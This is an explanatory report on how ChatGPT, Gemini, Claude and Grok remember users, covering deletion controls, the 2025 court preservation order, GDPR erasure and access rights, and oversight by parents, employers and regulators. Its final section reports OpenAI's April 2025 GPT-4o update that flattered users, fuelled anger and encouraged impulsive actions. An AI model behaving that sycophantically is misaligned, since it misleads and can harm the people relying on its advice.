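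Removing something that came from a connected app takes more work. In a March 2026 help page, Google told users to delete every chat containing the information and also disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in an old chat or in the app. Deleting the original email might make no difference for several days. A user who wants Gemini to stop using one emailed receipt therefore has to give up personalisation from all of Gmail or delete the email and wait to see whether that worked.

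By default, Google deletes saved chats after 18 months, but users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Deleting a chat does not remove copies that human reviewers have already examined. Google keeps these for up to three years but disconnects them from the user's account, so they should not affect personalisation.

Users can test memory's influence more easily than they can trace it. The March help page describes a "Try without personalization" option, which regenerates a personalised reply without past chats, instructions or connected apps. Comparing the two replies is quicker than setting up separate chats, but as with ChatGPT's temporary chats, one comparison is not enough to establish memory's influence and can't isolate the effect of a single memory. Users can also switch Personal Intelligence off for a whole chat, but Gemini can still use what they write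 there to personalise other conversations unless the chat is temporary.

According to Google's notice, users can also bring up their summary by asking "What do you know about me?" Where Memory summary is available, this should lead to details they can edit. Users without Memory summary get the kind of answer that Ellis found inconsistent and sometimes incomplete.

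## Anthropic's Claude: past-chat search and an editable summary

Claude got its first memory feature, a search tool for old conversations, on 11 August 2025. This was four months after ChatGPT began using chat history and two days before Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default. The tool was at first available only on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reported that Claude looked at past chats only when a user asked it to. BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations* describes Anthropic's demonstration, in which a user asks what they were working on before their vacation. Claude searches, lists five conversations and summarises them so the user can decide which to resume.

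### How the search works

Willison got Claude to print the descriptions of its two search tools. One, "conversation_search", finds past conversations relevant to a subject. The other, "recent_chats", fetches conversations by date, and Claude can choose the order, limit the time range or restrict the results to a project.

If a user asked, for example, "What did we decide about the kitchen floor?", the model would call the first tool, which adds passages from old chats to the context window. According to Anthropic, the call appears in the conversation, and the reply cites the original chats.

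Willison liked this because it let him see when and how Claude was using earlier conversations. He also relies on starting a new chat when one goes wrong, for example when the model keeps repeating the same bug. That still worked with Claude because new chats began with nothing from the old ones.

A visible search reveals less about why Claude found some passages and missed others. If the vegetarian user asks in May for "our chats about dinner" and Claude cites three conversations, none of them from March, the user may notice that the March chat is missing but can't tell whether it ranked fourth, Claude searched for the wrong thing, or the system never considered it. Anthropic confirms that the search uses retrieval-augmented generation, but doesn't explain on its help page how the system scores passages or how many it returns.

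*Reverse Engineering Anthropic's Conversational Architecture* infers from Claude's behaviour that the system keeps whole conversations together, and suggests it might be the first large-scale "post-RAG" design. Anthropic calls it RAG. Both descriptions could be right in a sense, since fetching whole conversations is still retrieval. The paper could not verify the internal details from outside, and watching the tool calls did not settle the question.

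Claude misses some conversations simply because its search doesn't cover them. A search from an ordinary chat covers only chats outside projects, and a search inside a project covers only that project. So if the March conversation took place in a project called "Home", Claude would not find it from an ordinary chat. Claude also can't search incognito chats (its version of temporary chats), and Anthropic designed it to skip conversations in which it used a person's linked bank accounts.

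### A profile that users could open

On 11 September 2025, Anthropic announced in *Bringing memory to teams at work* that Claude would also write a summary of what it had learned from past chats. Claude received this summary at the start of every new chat outside projects. Willison published his comparison with ChatGPT the next day and had to add an update, because Claude's design now looked, in his words, "much more similar to the OpenAI implementation". Team subscribers who turned the feature on had spent one month with the earlier design, in which each new chat started empty.

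According to its release notes, Anthropic introduced the summary for Enterprise accounts on 18 September, for Max subscribers on 23 October, and for Pro subscribers over the next two weeks. Free users got it on 2 March 2026, but searching past chats still requires a paid plan.

The summary was a synthesised profile, like ChatGPT's, but users could read it in the settings. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reported that users could see exactly what Claude remembered and edit it. Willison welcomed this as an answer to another of his complaints about ChatGPT, though he hadn't tried it because his subscription didn't include it yet.

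Anthropic still documents this version for the few organisations that use it. Claude summarises individual chats and combines what it learns from them into one text, which it updates every 24 hours. Deleting a chat also deletes its summary and changes the combined text within a day. Data exports include both the combined text and the individual summaries, with each summary linked to its chat. Someone who found a false statement in the combined text could therefore look through the summaries for its likely source, which ChatGPT's memory summary does not allow.

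Rewriting the summary daily could undo a user's corrections. If Claude wrongly wrote that a user was vegetarian and the user corrected it, the old chat would still contain the original remark, and the next rewrite might restore the mistake. Anthropic seems to have dealt with this by storing corrections separately. *The Four Commands*, a user's guide, shows two texts loading at the start of a conversation: the automatic summary and a numbered list of the user's edits, which stay until the user removes them. The guide also states that edits work only inside projects, which doesn't match Anthropic's instructions, so it may be wrong about other details. But Anthropic's help pages mention a "Manage edits" button in this version, which supports the guide's description of a separate list.

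### From a daily summary to separate topics

On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with individual entries that Claude updates during conversations. From 25 August, users could find all the entries in a list of short files sorted by topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which a user can correct in one file for every later conversation. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, now shares this memory when it runs in the cloud, so an entry may come from a task as well as a chat.

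| | Daily summary | Topics, as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Claude updates it | Every 24 hours, from many chats | During a chat |
| How users correct it | Tell Claude what to change | Edit the topic's text, or tell Claude |
| Effect of deleting a chat | Its contents leave the summary within 24 hours | The entries stay |
| Projects | Each has a separate memory | Memory passes between a project and ordinary chats, unless the user turns this off |

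Under the old rule, deleting the March chat would have removed the vegetarian remark from Claude's memory by the next day, unless the user had mentioned it elsewhere. Now the entry stays until the user deletes it separately, as with ChatGPT's saved memories. Someone who learned how Claude worked in 2025 could easily delete a chat about applying for another job without realising that Claude still has a note about it.

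Corrections probably last longer, however, because no daily process rebuilds the memory from old chats, though Claude can still rewrite a topic in a later conversation. Anthropic mentions no version history, so a user who returns to a topic after a month may not be able to tell their own sentences from Claude's.

Projects have become less separate. In September 2025, Anthropic described their boundaries as a "safety guardrail" that contained sensitive conversations, and a version of its help page from about the end of August 2026 still promised each project a separate memory. According to the current version, Claude uses a project's memory alongside memory from ordinary chats, and can bring up what it learned in the project outside it. Claude still doesn't use the memory of other projects within a project. A consultant who relied on the earlier promise and put a confidential client's work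 in a project now has to open that project's page and switch off "Use account memory" to keep that work separate. The help page doesn't specify whether the change applies to existing projects or only new ones.

Employees can also lose access to their entries. At the end of August, turning memory off for an organisation immediately deleted everyone's entries. Anthropic now keeps them, which prevents accidental losses and lets Claude use them again if the organisation turns memory back on. While memory is off, however, employees cannot view or delete them in their settings.

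Anthropic handled the move from summary to topics more openly. Until 9 September, users could export their old summary and paste back anything that seemed to be missing from Claude's memory. This was possible only because the old summary was readable.

### Sensitive topics

By default, Claude doesn't store information about health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. Users can change this, which Anthropic suggests might be useful for someone with a gluten allergy who often asks for recipes. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, so Claude doesn't save the information there. This is a stronger safeguard than ChatGPT's "Memory updated" tag, which researchers found did not always appear. Anthropic doesn't promise a similar notice for ordinary topics.

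Claude never saves some details, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks it to. If a user turns on the sensitive-topics setting and later turns it off, Claude removes the sensitive entries it has saved.

These rules cover stored memory, and Anthropic lists no equivalent exception for search, so a past conversation about an illness can presumably still come up when a subscriber asks Claude to look for it or for something related. Turning memory off for one chat doesn't prevent this, because the chat stays in the history and Claude can find it later. To keep a conversation out of both memory and search, users have to start it in incognito mode.

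### Whether users see the same text as the model

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says users can view their memory in settings "exactly how Claude sees it", whereas OpenAI warns that its memory summary leaves things out. Anthropic also suggests asking Claude to write out its memories word for word, which gives users a second text to compare with the first. If Claude's answer includes an accurate statement that appears in neither the settings nor an old chat, that would be a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim. Matching texts would be weaker evidence for the claim, since Claude could leave something out of its answer, so for now users mostly have to trust Anthropic.

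Even if the promise is true, it applies to what Claude has stored, and a particular reply may use only some of that. This mattered less with the daily summary, because the whole text went into every new chat outside projects, so a user who read it knew roughly what the model had received. Anthropic says Claude "reads and updates" the newer entries "during your conversations", which leaves unclear whether the model receives every topic each time or opens only a few. If it opens only a few, a user could read the entire list and still not know which topics were in the context window when Claude wrote a particular reply.

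The citations don't fill this gap. In the August version of its help page, Anthropic said that they appear when Claude references previous conversations. It has since added "through search", and does not say that Claude will cite a topic when it uses one. A remark that Claude has saved as a topic may therefore influence a reply without any label, even though the same remark would come with a link to its source if Claude found it by searching.

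Claude's editable topics let users test the effect of a single memory, which they can't do with the unpersonalised replies from ChatGPT and Gemini. A user who suspects that one topic is affecting Claude's advice can copy its text, delete the topic, and ask the same question in several new chats, then restore the topic and ask again. They should turn off past-chat search first, or Claude might find the same information in an old conversation, and check that Claude hasn't saved the topic again during the test.

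### Moving memory between assistants

From the September 2025 launch, Anthropic offered instructions for importing and exporting memory. By early March 2026 it had a simpler method, which Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* presents as a single copy and paste. The user gives a prompt to the assistant they are importing from, as with the tool Google launched for Gemini later that month.

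Users can also use the prompt to see what the other assistant remembers about them. It is an instruction to list every stored memory, with dates and in the user's own words where possible, without summarising or omitting anything. DeepakNess (2026), a blogger who tried it on Gemini, got "a lot of memories that I didn't even expect", including that he owned a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and used the automation tool n8n. Google did not give Gemini users a page for such inferences until eight months later. The other assistant can still invent or miss entries, although the prompt ends with a question about whether the list is complete.

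Claude selects key information from the pasted text and saves it as separate entries instead of storing the text verbatim. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep some of the material, particularly personal details unrelated to work. Users can check the result under Topics.

### Grok and the chats behind an answer

Claude still lacks a control that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, introduced in April 2025, four months before Claude could search old chats. According to Social Media Today, a "Referenced chats" button below Grok's answers showed what they were based on, and users could remove those references from Grok's memory. *Grok's Memory Feature Takes Aim at ChatGPT But Divides Users* (Nnamani, 2025) quotes xAI's promise that users can "see exactly what Grok knows and choose what to forget."

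MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025) noted that making Grok forget a chat did not delete it from the user's history, so users could keep a conversation but stop Grok from drawing on it. Claude's citations offer only the option to delete the old conversation. To exclude a particular chat from search, Anthropic advises using incognito mode, which the user has to choose before the chat begins.

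Like Claude's citations, a list of referenced chats doesn't show how much each chat affected the answer. xAI also documented the feature poorly. In its consumer FAQ of 12 May 2025, xAI (2025) explained how to delete conversations and how to personalise Grok with data from the social network X, but did not mention memory or forgetting single chats. Users could not learn from the FAQ whether forgetting a chat also removed anything Grok had already learned from it.

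Grok has since moved towards a summary too. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Web* (2026), which tracks changes to the website, recorded memory editing in the settings in June 2026. By 15 August, according to Tech Dev Notes, users could select text in Grok's memory summary to correct or remove it.

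## Deleting one fact from ChatGPT

In March, a ChatGPT user types "I've just found out I have epilepsy", attaches a letter from the hospital and asks what the letter means. Memory is on, and the user has connected a Gmail account that contains an email about a follow-up appointment. In November, the user decides to delete the diagnosis from ChatGPT.

ChatGPT has no single control for deleting a fact. On its memory help page, OpenAI tells users to remove the information from every place it appears. By November, the diagnosis could be in the March chat (archived or not), a saved memory such as "User has epilepsy", the profile and the memory summary. The letter may be in the Library, where ChatGPT automatically saves many uploaded files, and the email is still in Gmail. ChatGPT may also have repeated the diagnosis in other chats. If the user asked for help with a road trip in June and ChatGPT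 warned about driving with epilepsy, the June chat contains the diagnosis too, although the user never typed it there.

### What each control removes

| Action | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the March chat | Nothing | The chat, which memory can still use |
| Delete the March chat | The conversation and any email content retained in it | The saved memory, the letter in the Library, the email in Gmail and the June chat |
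| Delete the saved memory | The note | Every chat that mentions the diagnosis, and possibly a log of the note for up to 30 days |
| Select "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | Everything, though ChatGPT should bring it up less |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Select "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | The chats |
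| Delete the letter from the Library | The saved copy, including in projects that use it | Anything from the letter that appears in a chat |
| Disconnect Gmail | ChatGPT's future access to the account | The email, and chats that already used it |

A deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, and its support staff cannot restore it. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and the schedule does not cover a chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Deleting a chat also can't change a model that OpenAI has already trained on it.

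The letter has to be deleted separately. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* describes a Trash folder, available to some users, from which they can restore a file for up to 30 days. OpenAI also schedules deleted files for permanent deletion within 30 days, but does not specify whether that period starts when the file enters or leaves the Trash. Users can avoid this uncertainty by selecting "Delete forever".

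Locking the March chat would not help much either, because ChatGPT keeps whatever it remembered before the user locked it.

OpenAI says "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to the information but leaves the original source in place, though users could easily mistake it for deletion. Someone who shares a screen at work might not want ChatGPT to mention their diagnosis, but might still want it to avoid recommending a job with night shifts. OpenAI does not explain whether ChatGPT can still use the diagnosis this way without mentioning it. If it can, the user would get different advice without seeing why, and would be less likely to notice that ChatGPT still had the diagnosis.

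The help page is also unclear about how to remove one line from the memory summary. OpenAI tells users to "delete an item" there, but the controls it lists are corrections, "Don't mention this again" and deletion of the whole memory. A user could presumably type "Remove my epilepsy diagnosis" as a correction. The statement "I don't have epilepsy" would be false, and might replace one sentence about the illness with another.

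### The order of deletion

If the user deletes the saved memory before the March chat, ChatGPT can read the chat again and remember the diagnosis again. OpenAI similarly warns on its help page that when a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

It therefore makes sense to delete the sources first (the March and June chats, the letter and the email), then the saved memory and the line in the summary. Finding all the chats may take some work. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* suggests a data export to confirm which chats are still in an account. The user could search that export for "epilepsy", "seizure" and the name of any medication. Asking ChatGPT in an ordinary chat to forget the diagnosis creates another chat that mentions it, so the user would have to delete that one too.

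A more thorough method is to clear the whole profile. If the account has the "Reference chat history" switch, the user can delete the sources, turn the switch off, wait 30 days and turn it on again. ChatGPT would then rebuild its memory from chats that no longer mention epilepsy. The user would lose the rest of the profile, at least for a while.

### One sentence from several chats

Even then, the diagnosis could come back without anyone mentioning it again. The user might also have asked about long train journeys in April, poor sleep in May and side effects of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, in July. The background process might summarize these chats as "User travels by train, protects their sleep and takes lamotrigine." None of the three chats contains the word "epilepsy". A search for the drug's name would find the July chat, but probably not the other two. Doctors also prescribe lamotrigine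 for bipolar disorder, so a later rewrite could record the wrong illness.

A saved memory is easier to deal with because it is one item the user can see and delete. A sentence in a profile may depend on the March chat entirely, partly or not at all. OpenAI says deletions and memory updates can take time to spread. This implies that deleting a chat can change the profile, but OpenAI does not describe how the system finds every sentence that drew on that chat.

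The memory summary is incomplete, so users cannot confirm from it that the sentence about lamotrigine is gone. OpenAI describes "Delete and turn off memory" as deleting the remembered information "shown in the summary", but does not say whether it also deletes details the summary left out.

### A test the user can run

The user can check whether the diagnosis still affects replies, ideally by running the same test before and after deleting anything. If the test didn't detect the diagnosis before the deletion, it reveals little afterwards.

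1. Open a personalised temporary chat.
2. Ask a question to which epilepsy is relevant, without naming it, such as "Help me plan a week of driving around Scotland."
3. Repeat the question in about ten separate chats, and note how many replies mention seizures, medication or restrictions on driving.
4. Do the same in unpersonalised temporary chats, to see how often ChatGPT mentions these things to anyone.
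5. Delete the diagnosis everywhere, allow time for the changes to take effect, and repeat both sets.

If the personalised replies still mention seizures and the unpersonalised ones don't, ChatGPT probably still has a source for that fact. The source may not be a memory, because personalised temporary chats can also use custom instructions and connected services. The user should therefore check Gmail before concluding that the fact is still in the profile.

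A clean result is much weaker evidence. Suppose the profile still contains the diagnosis and it would show up in one reply in five. Ten replies would all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If it would show up in only one reply in twenty, ten replies would all miss it about 60% of the time, and the user would need 59 replies to bring that chance below 5%. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, so a detail could easily stay unused through a series of tests.

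After a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT's replies should leave the fact out even if ChatGPT has kept everything, so the test can't show whether the fact was deleted. The test also can't detect a copy that OpenAI stores but does not give to the model, such as the log of a deleted memory. In 2025, OpenAI had to keep a very large number of such copies.

### The 2025 preservation order

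The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence. In January 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She was not satisfied that OpenAI had done this or would do it without a court order, so on 13 May she directed it to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Wang's *Order* (2025) applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

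OpenAI asked her to reconsider. She refused in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025) on 16 May, and repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many people did this, the remaining logs would contain too few examples of copying, and a sample of them would mislead the court.

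In its 3 June objection, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence such people existed. It was already keeping tens of billions of conversations that they could sample. It also pointed out that people use ChatGPT to learn about a relative's illness or to share private thoughts, and that it normally purged deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That inference is reasonable for a few users, but the order also applied to everyone who had deleted a chat about their health.

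The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). It also covered developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them.

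Wang told the parties on 27 May that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. It lasted about four and a half months. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve new deletions as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and the agreement set no date for deleting the rest. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, most of them apparently news sites.

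According to a 22 October update to Lightcap's post, OpenAI still held user data from April to September 2025. The order took effect in May, so the April data may come from chats that users had deleted in the 30 days before that and OpenAI had not yet purged.

If someone in the United States told ChatGPT about a diagnosis in March 2025 and deleted the chat on 1 June, it would have disappeared from their history at once, just as it would have before the order. OpenAI would normally have erased the chat by about 1 July, but the order required the company to preserve it, and OpenAI may still have it. Nothing in the chat history would have shown that OpenAI had kept the chat, and Lightcap's post did not appear until 5 June, more than three weeks after the order. The test with temporary chats would not have revealed the preserved copy either, because OpenAI was not supposed to use such copies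 for personalisation.

The publishers and OpenAI dispute how fully the company complied with the order. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleged that OpenAI kept deleting chats afterward. The two sides had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, and the publishers say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of them because of the deletions. OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in the copyright case, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

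If the publishers are right, some users' chats disappeared while OpenAI was under a court order to keep them. That would be some evidence that ordinary deletion works, although the claim comes from OpenAI's opponents, who have an interest in the result. It would also mean that people who assumed from the order that OpenAI still had their chats could have been wrong.

The motion also quotes OpenAI's explanation at a hearing in May 2026 that the company keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back", and it describes a collection of 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has said that such copies come from the same body of conversations as the 20 million sample. Its retention rules make an exception for chats it has already de-identified, so a de-identified copy could outlast the original. A copy of the March chat might then still contain the sentence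 about epilepsy, without a link to the user's account.

All of this evidence concerns conversation logs. Neither of Wang's orders mentions saved memories or profiles, so the case does not show how long OpenAI kept those after users deleted them.

### The European right to erasure

People in the European Union can also ask OpenAI to delete information under Article 17 of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if, for example, it no longer needs the data, handled it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn and has no other legal basis. A person can also object to the processing, and the organisation must then erase the data unless it has overriding legitimate grounds to continue. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take two more months for complex requests.

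The law gives health data extra protection, so an organisation needs a specific exception to process it. Explicit consent is the exception that most obviously fits a chat assistant. If OpenAI relied on consent to remember the diagnosis, the user could withdraw that consent and ask OpenAI to erase the diagnosis.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whoever produced it, so the right to erasure can cover inferences even though Article 17 does not mention them. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments can relate to a person as much as facts do. An inference such as "User probably has epilepsy" would almost certainly be personal data too, even if it were false. European regulators' guidelines on profiling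 apply the right to erasure to both the profile and the data used to create it.

The sentence about trains, sleep and lamotrigine is harder to classify because it does not name an illness. In 2022, the same court held that information such as a spouse's name counts as sensitive if someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. By that reasoning, a statement about taking lamotrigine is probably health data, though a preference for trains on its own probably is not.

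OpenAI might therefore erase the mention of the drug but keep the train journeys. Whether that satisfies the request could depend on how the user worded it. If the user asks OpenAI to delete only the March chat, it may delete nothing else. A safer request would cover the diagnosis, any statement OpenAI inferred from it, and any statement that reveals it. But the user may not know which statements exist, and might first have to request a copy of their data, which is a separate right.

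The right has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet an obligation under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A US court order is not an obligation under EU law, so OpenAI would have had a stronger argument under the exception for legal claims. It would still have had to show that keeping deleted chats from so many uninvolved people was necessary. Lightcap's post included the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, but he did not answer yes or no. He wrote that OpenAI was taking steps to comply because it had to follow the law, and that the Times's demand did not fit OpenAI's privacy standards.

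The October agreement released OpenAI from keeping most of the European chats, without giving a reason. The exemption depends on where a request came from, so it may not cover a German user who told ChatGPT about a diagnosis during a trip to New York and deleted the chat that summer.

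## What parents, administrators, researchers and regulators can examine

Users can at least open their own accounts to look for what an assistant remembers, but parents, employers and researchers depend on the access that the company or the law gives them. Parents and workplace administrators can generally turn off ChatGPT's memory, but OpenAI doesn't describe a way for either to read it.

### Parents of linked teen accounts

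OpenAI lets parents link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and manage some of the teenager's settings. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists "Reference saved memories" as one of these settings. It is on by default, except possibly in some regions, and the teenager can't change it while the accounts are linked. ChatGPT can reference chat history only while this setting is on, so turning it off should stop ChatGPT from using both saved memories and past chats. OpenAI doesn't explain on its memory help page what the setting does on an account with improved memory.

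A parent who links their account to a teenager's can't see the teenager's conversations or chat history, and OpenAI mentions no way for a parent to open the saved memories or the memory summary. If OpenAI's reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm, the parent may get a notification that briefly describes the type of concern. The notification doesn't include a transcript, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide one. The parent therefore can't find out whether ChatGPT had stored something about the teenager's state of mind, or whether that had affected its replies.

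There is a good case for this limit. Teenagers may ask ChatGPT about things they aren't ready to discuss at home, such as their sexuality, and a list of notes would reveal those conversations. Audits found that ChatGPT wrote most saved notes without being asked, so the teenager might not know what a parent would find. A parent and teenager who both want to check the notes can still open the settings together on the teenager's device.

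The switch also depends on the teenager's cooperation, because either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager unlinks them, but the parent can then no longer manage the settings. Turning saved memories off does not delete them, so ChatGPT could presumably use them again once the teenager turned the setting back on.

### Workplace administrators

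The owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace can turn memory off for everyone in it. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, this deletes the members' saved memories. Anthropic, by contrast, now keeps employees' entries when an organisation turns Claude's memory off. Deletion protects employees' privacy but can destroy evidence. If an owner suspects that an incorrect saved memory led ChatGPT to give an employee bad advice, turning memory off would stop the problem but also erase the memory that might explain it.

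OpenAI doesn't say in the FAQ whether owners can read members' memories. It says that memories belong to individual accounts and that members can't share them with colleagues, which suggests that owners can't open them directly. Large organisations may have other ways to read them, such as legal compliance tools. On its general memory page, OpenAI says that administrators can manage memory settings and decide which roles may use them, but it doesn't mention whether administrators can read what ChatGPT has stored.

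An employee who accepts an invitation to a Business workspace can also choose to merge their personal account into it. The merge moves all their conversations and memories, permanently deletes the personal workspace, and can't be reversed. A note about a divorce would then be in an account under the employer's control, and the workspace owner could delete it, along with everyone else's notes, without seeing it.

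OpenAI turns improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and for Enterprise customers with a Regulated Workspace, but administrators can make it available to everyone or to particular roles. The feature is not covered by OpenAI's business associate agreement, the contract that US health-privacy law requires when a company handles patient information for a healthcare provider. OpenAI tells users not to enter patient information when they use improved memory, and says that project-only memory does not change this. It gives no reason for either restriction.

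A hospital administrator who enables improved memory therefore has to rely on staff to keep patients' details out of their chats. OpenAI advises administrators to review who will have access and tell them about the restriction. It doesn't describe a way for administrators to check the resulting profiles for patients' details.

### Researchers and the right of access

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in the European Union the right to find out whether an organisation is processing their personal data, and why, for how long and with whom it shares the data. Under Article 15(3), the organisation must also provide a copy. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the copy must reproduce all the data faithfully and intelligibly, so a general description is not enough. ChatGPT's memory summary would not meet that standard if the full profile contained more personal data. However, the right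 to a copy must not harm the rights of others, and a company might argue that the exact text would reveal trade secrets.

This right made data donation possible. Companies rarely give outsiders access to users' accounts, but users can obtain their own files and pass them on. Dash and colleagues used InVivoGPT, a collection of donated ChatGPT histories. Its files included each person's conversations, a list of the chats they had shared, and their ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

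Data donation also works where the GDPR doesn't apply. About a third of the people whose memories Dash and colleagues examined were in the United States, and Zaman and Hoque studied 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had used ChatGPT's export feature. Using the export feature makes much larger and more varied samples possible, but it lets OpenAI decide what researchers receive. Zaman and Hoque believe that ChatGPT exports no longer include memory entries. Someone in the EU could still make a formal request that names the profile, and complain to a regulator if OpenAI sent only the standard file, but a donor in Nigeria could not rely on the GDPR to do this.

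Researchers also have to remove information that would identify donors. Zaman and Hoque's software replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels as soon as the files arrived. That was sensible, but it prevents some checks. If a chat and a note both contain only a label for a location, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT recorded the right city.

ChatGPT's exports probably don't include the synthesised profile. Neither research team describes a file containing one, although some donors must have had profiles by the time they exported their data. Claude's exports include the older daily summary for the few organisations that still use it. It is less clear whether they now include the newer topics, though users can copy those from the settings.

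Both donation studies covered only ChatGPT, so the question remains open for Gemini. Google generates the Memory summary page when a user opens it, so there may be no finished page to export, only the information Gemini uses to write it. To see what Gemini left out, a researcher would need both that information and a copy of the page.

### Regulators

European data-protection authorities have the broadest powers of any outside overseer. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can require a company to hand over all the personal data and other information they need for an investigation, and can inspect its equipment. They can also order the company to correct or erase data, or ban it from processing the data. A regulator could therefore read a user's full profile and make the company stop using it.

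The guidance regulators published in 2026 was mostly about AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and it covered memory as one part of an agent. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gave memory the most attention. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) discusses how hard it is to exercise data rights over an agent's memory. It recommends measures such as separating memory into compartments, filtering what goes into it, setting strict retention periods and disabling storage. It also proposes making agents' actions traceable and their behaviour repeatable, which would help anyone investigating a strange reply. But the guidance is for organisations that use agents to process personal data and excludes domestic use, so it doesn't directly help someone who talks to ChatGPT at home.

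In what it called early thoughts on agents, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, concluded that a system's design affects how people can exercise their data rights. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) highlighted the ICO's warning about accuracy: agents increasingly reuse information they already hold, so a false statement in memory can cause errors in many later tasks. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO also noted that opaque data flows make it hard for organisations to honour requests for access and correction. This applies to synthesised profiles too, because a company that can't tell which chats produced a sentence will struggle to correct it everywhere.

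Ireland's Data Protection Commission has gone beyond guidance. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train models on private messages that agents or "personalised intelligence tools" had read. The regulator was also concerned that people who write to someone with a connected account probably don't know that an agent may read their messages.

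These commitments cover only training, so they would not stop an assistant from reading a user's email to personalise its replies. The Irish regulator said it would continue to assess other data-protection issues with these tools, but it has not ruled on whether users must be able to read a profile.

The lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) argue in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that existing US privacy law already covers much of assistant memory. A company usually keeps remembered information in searchable storage, much like a customer database, so duties to provide access, correct errors and delete data may apply. They add that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. A Californian might be able to demand the sentence "User probably has epilepsy" as well as the chats behind it. This is a law firm's reading, and a company could contest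 it.

### What OpenAI missed in April 2025

OpenAI doesn't face the same obstacles as outsiders, because it runs the model and stores the memories. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) also describes people OpenAI pays to read users' chats. Yet in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was plainly too agreeable.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April, two weeks after ChatGPT started using chat history. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

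Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

In its early explanation, OpenAI said it thought several changes had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. One change was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also listed better use of memory among the update's improvements, but didn't describe what had changed.

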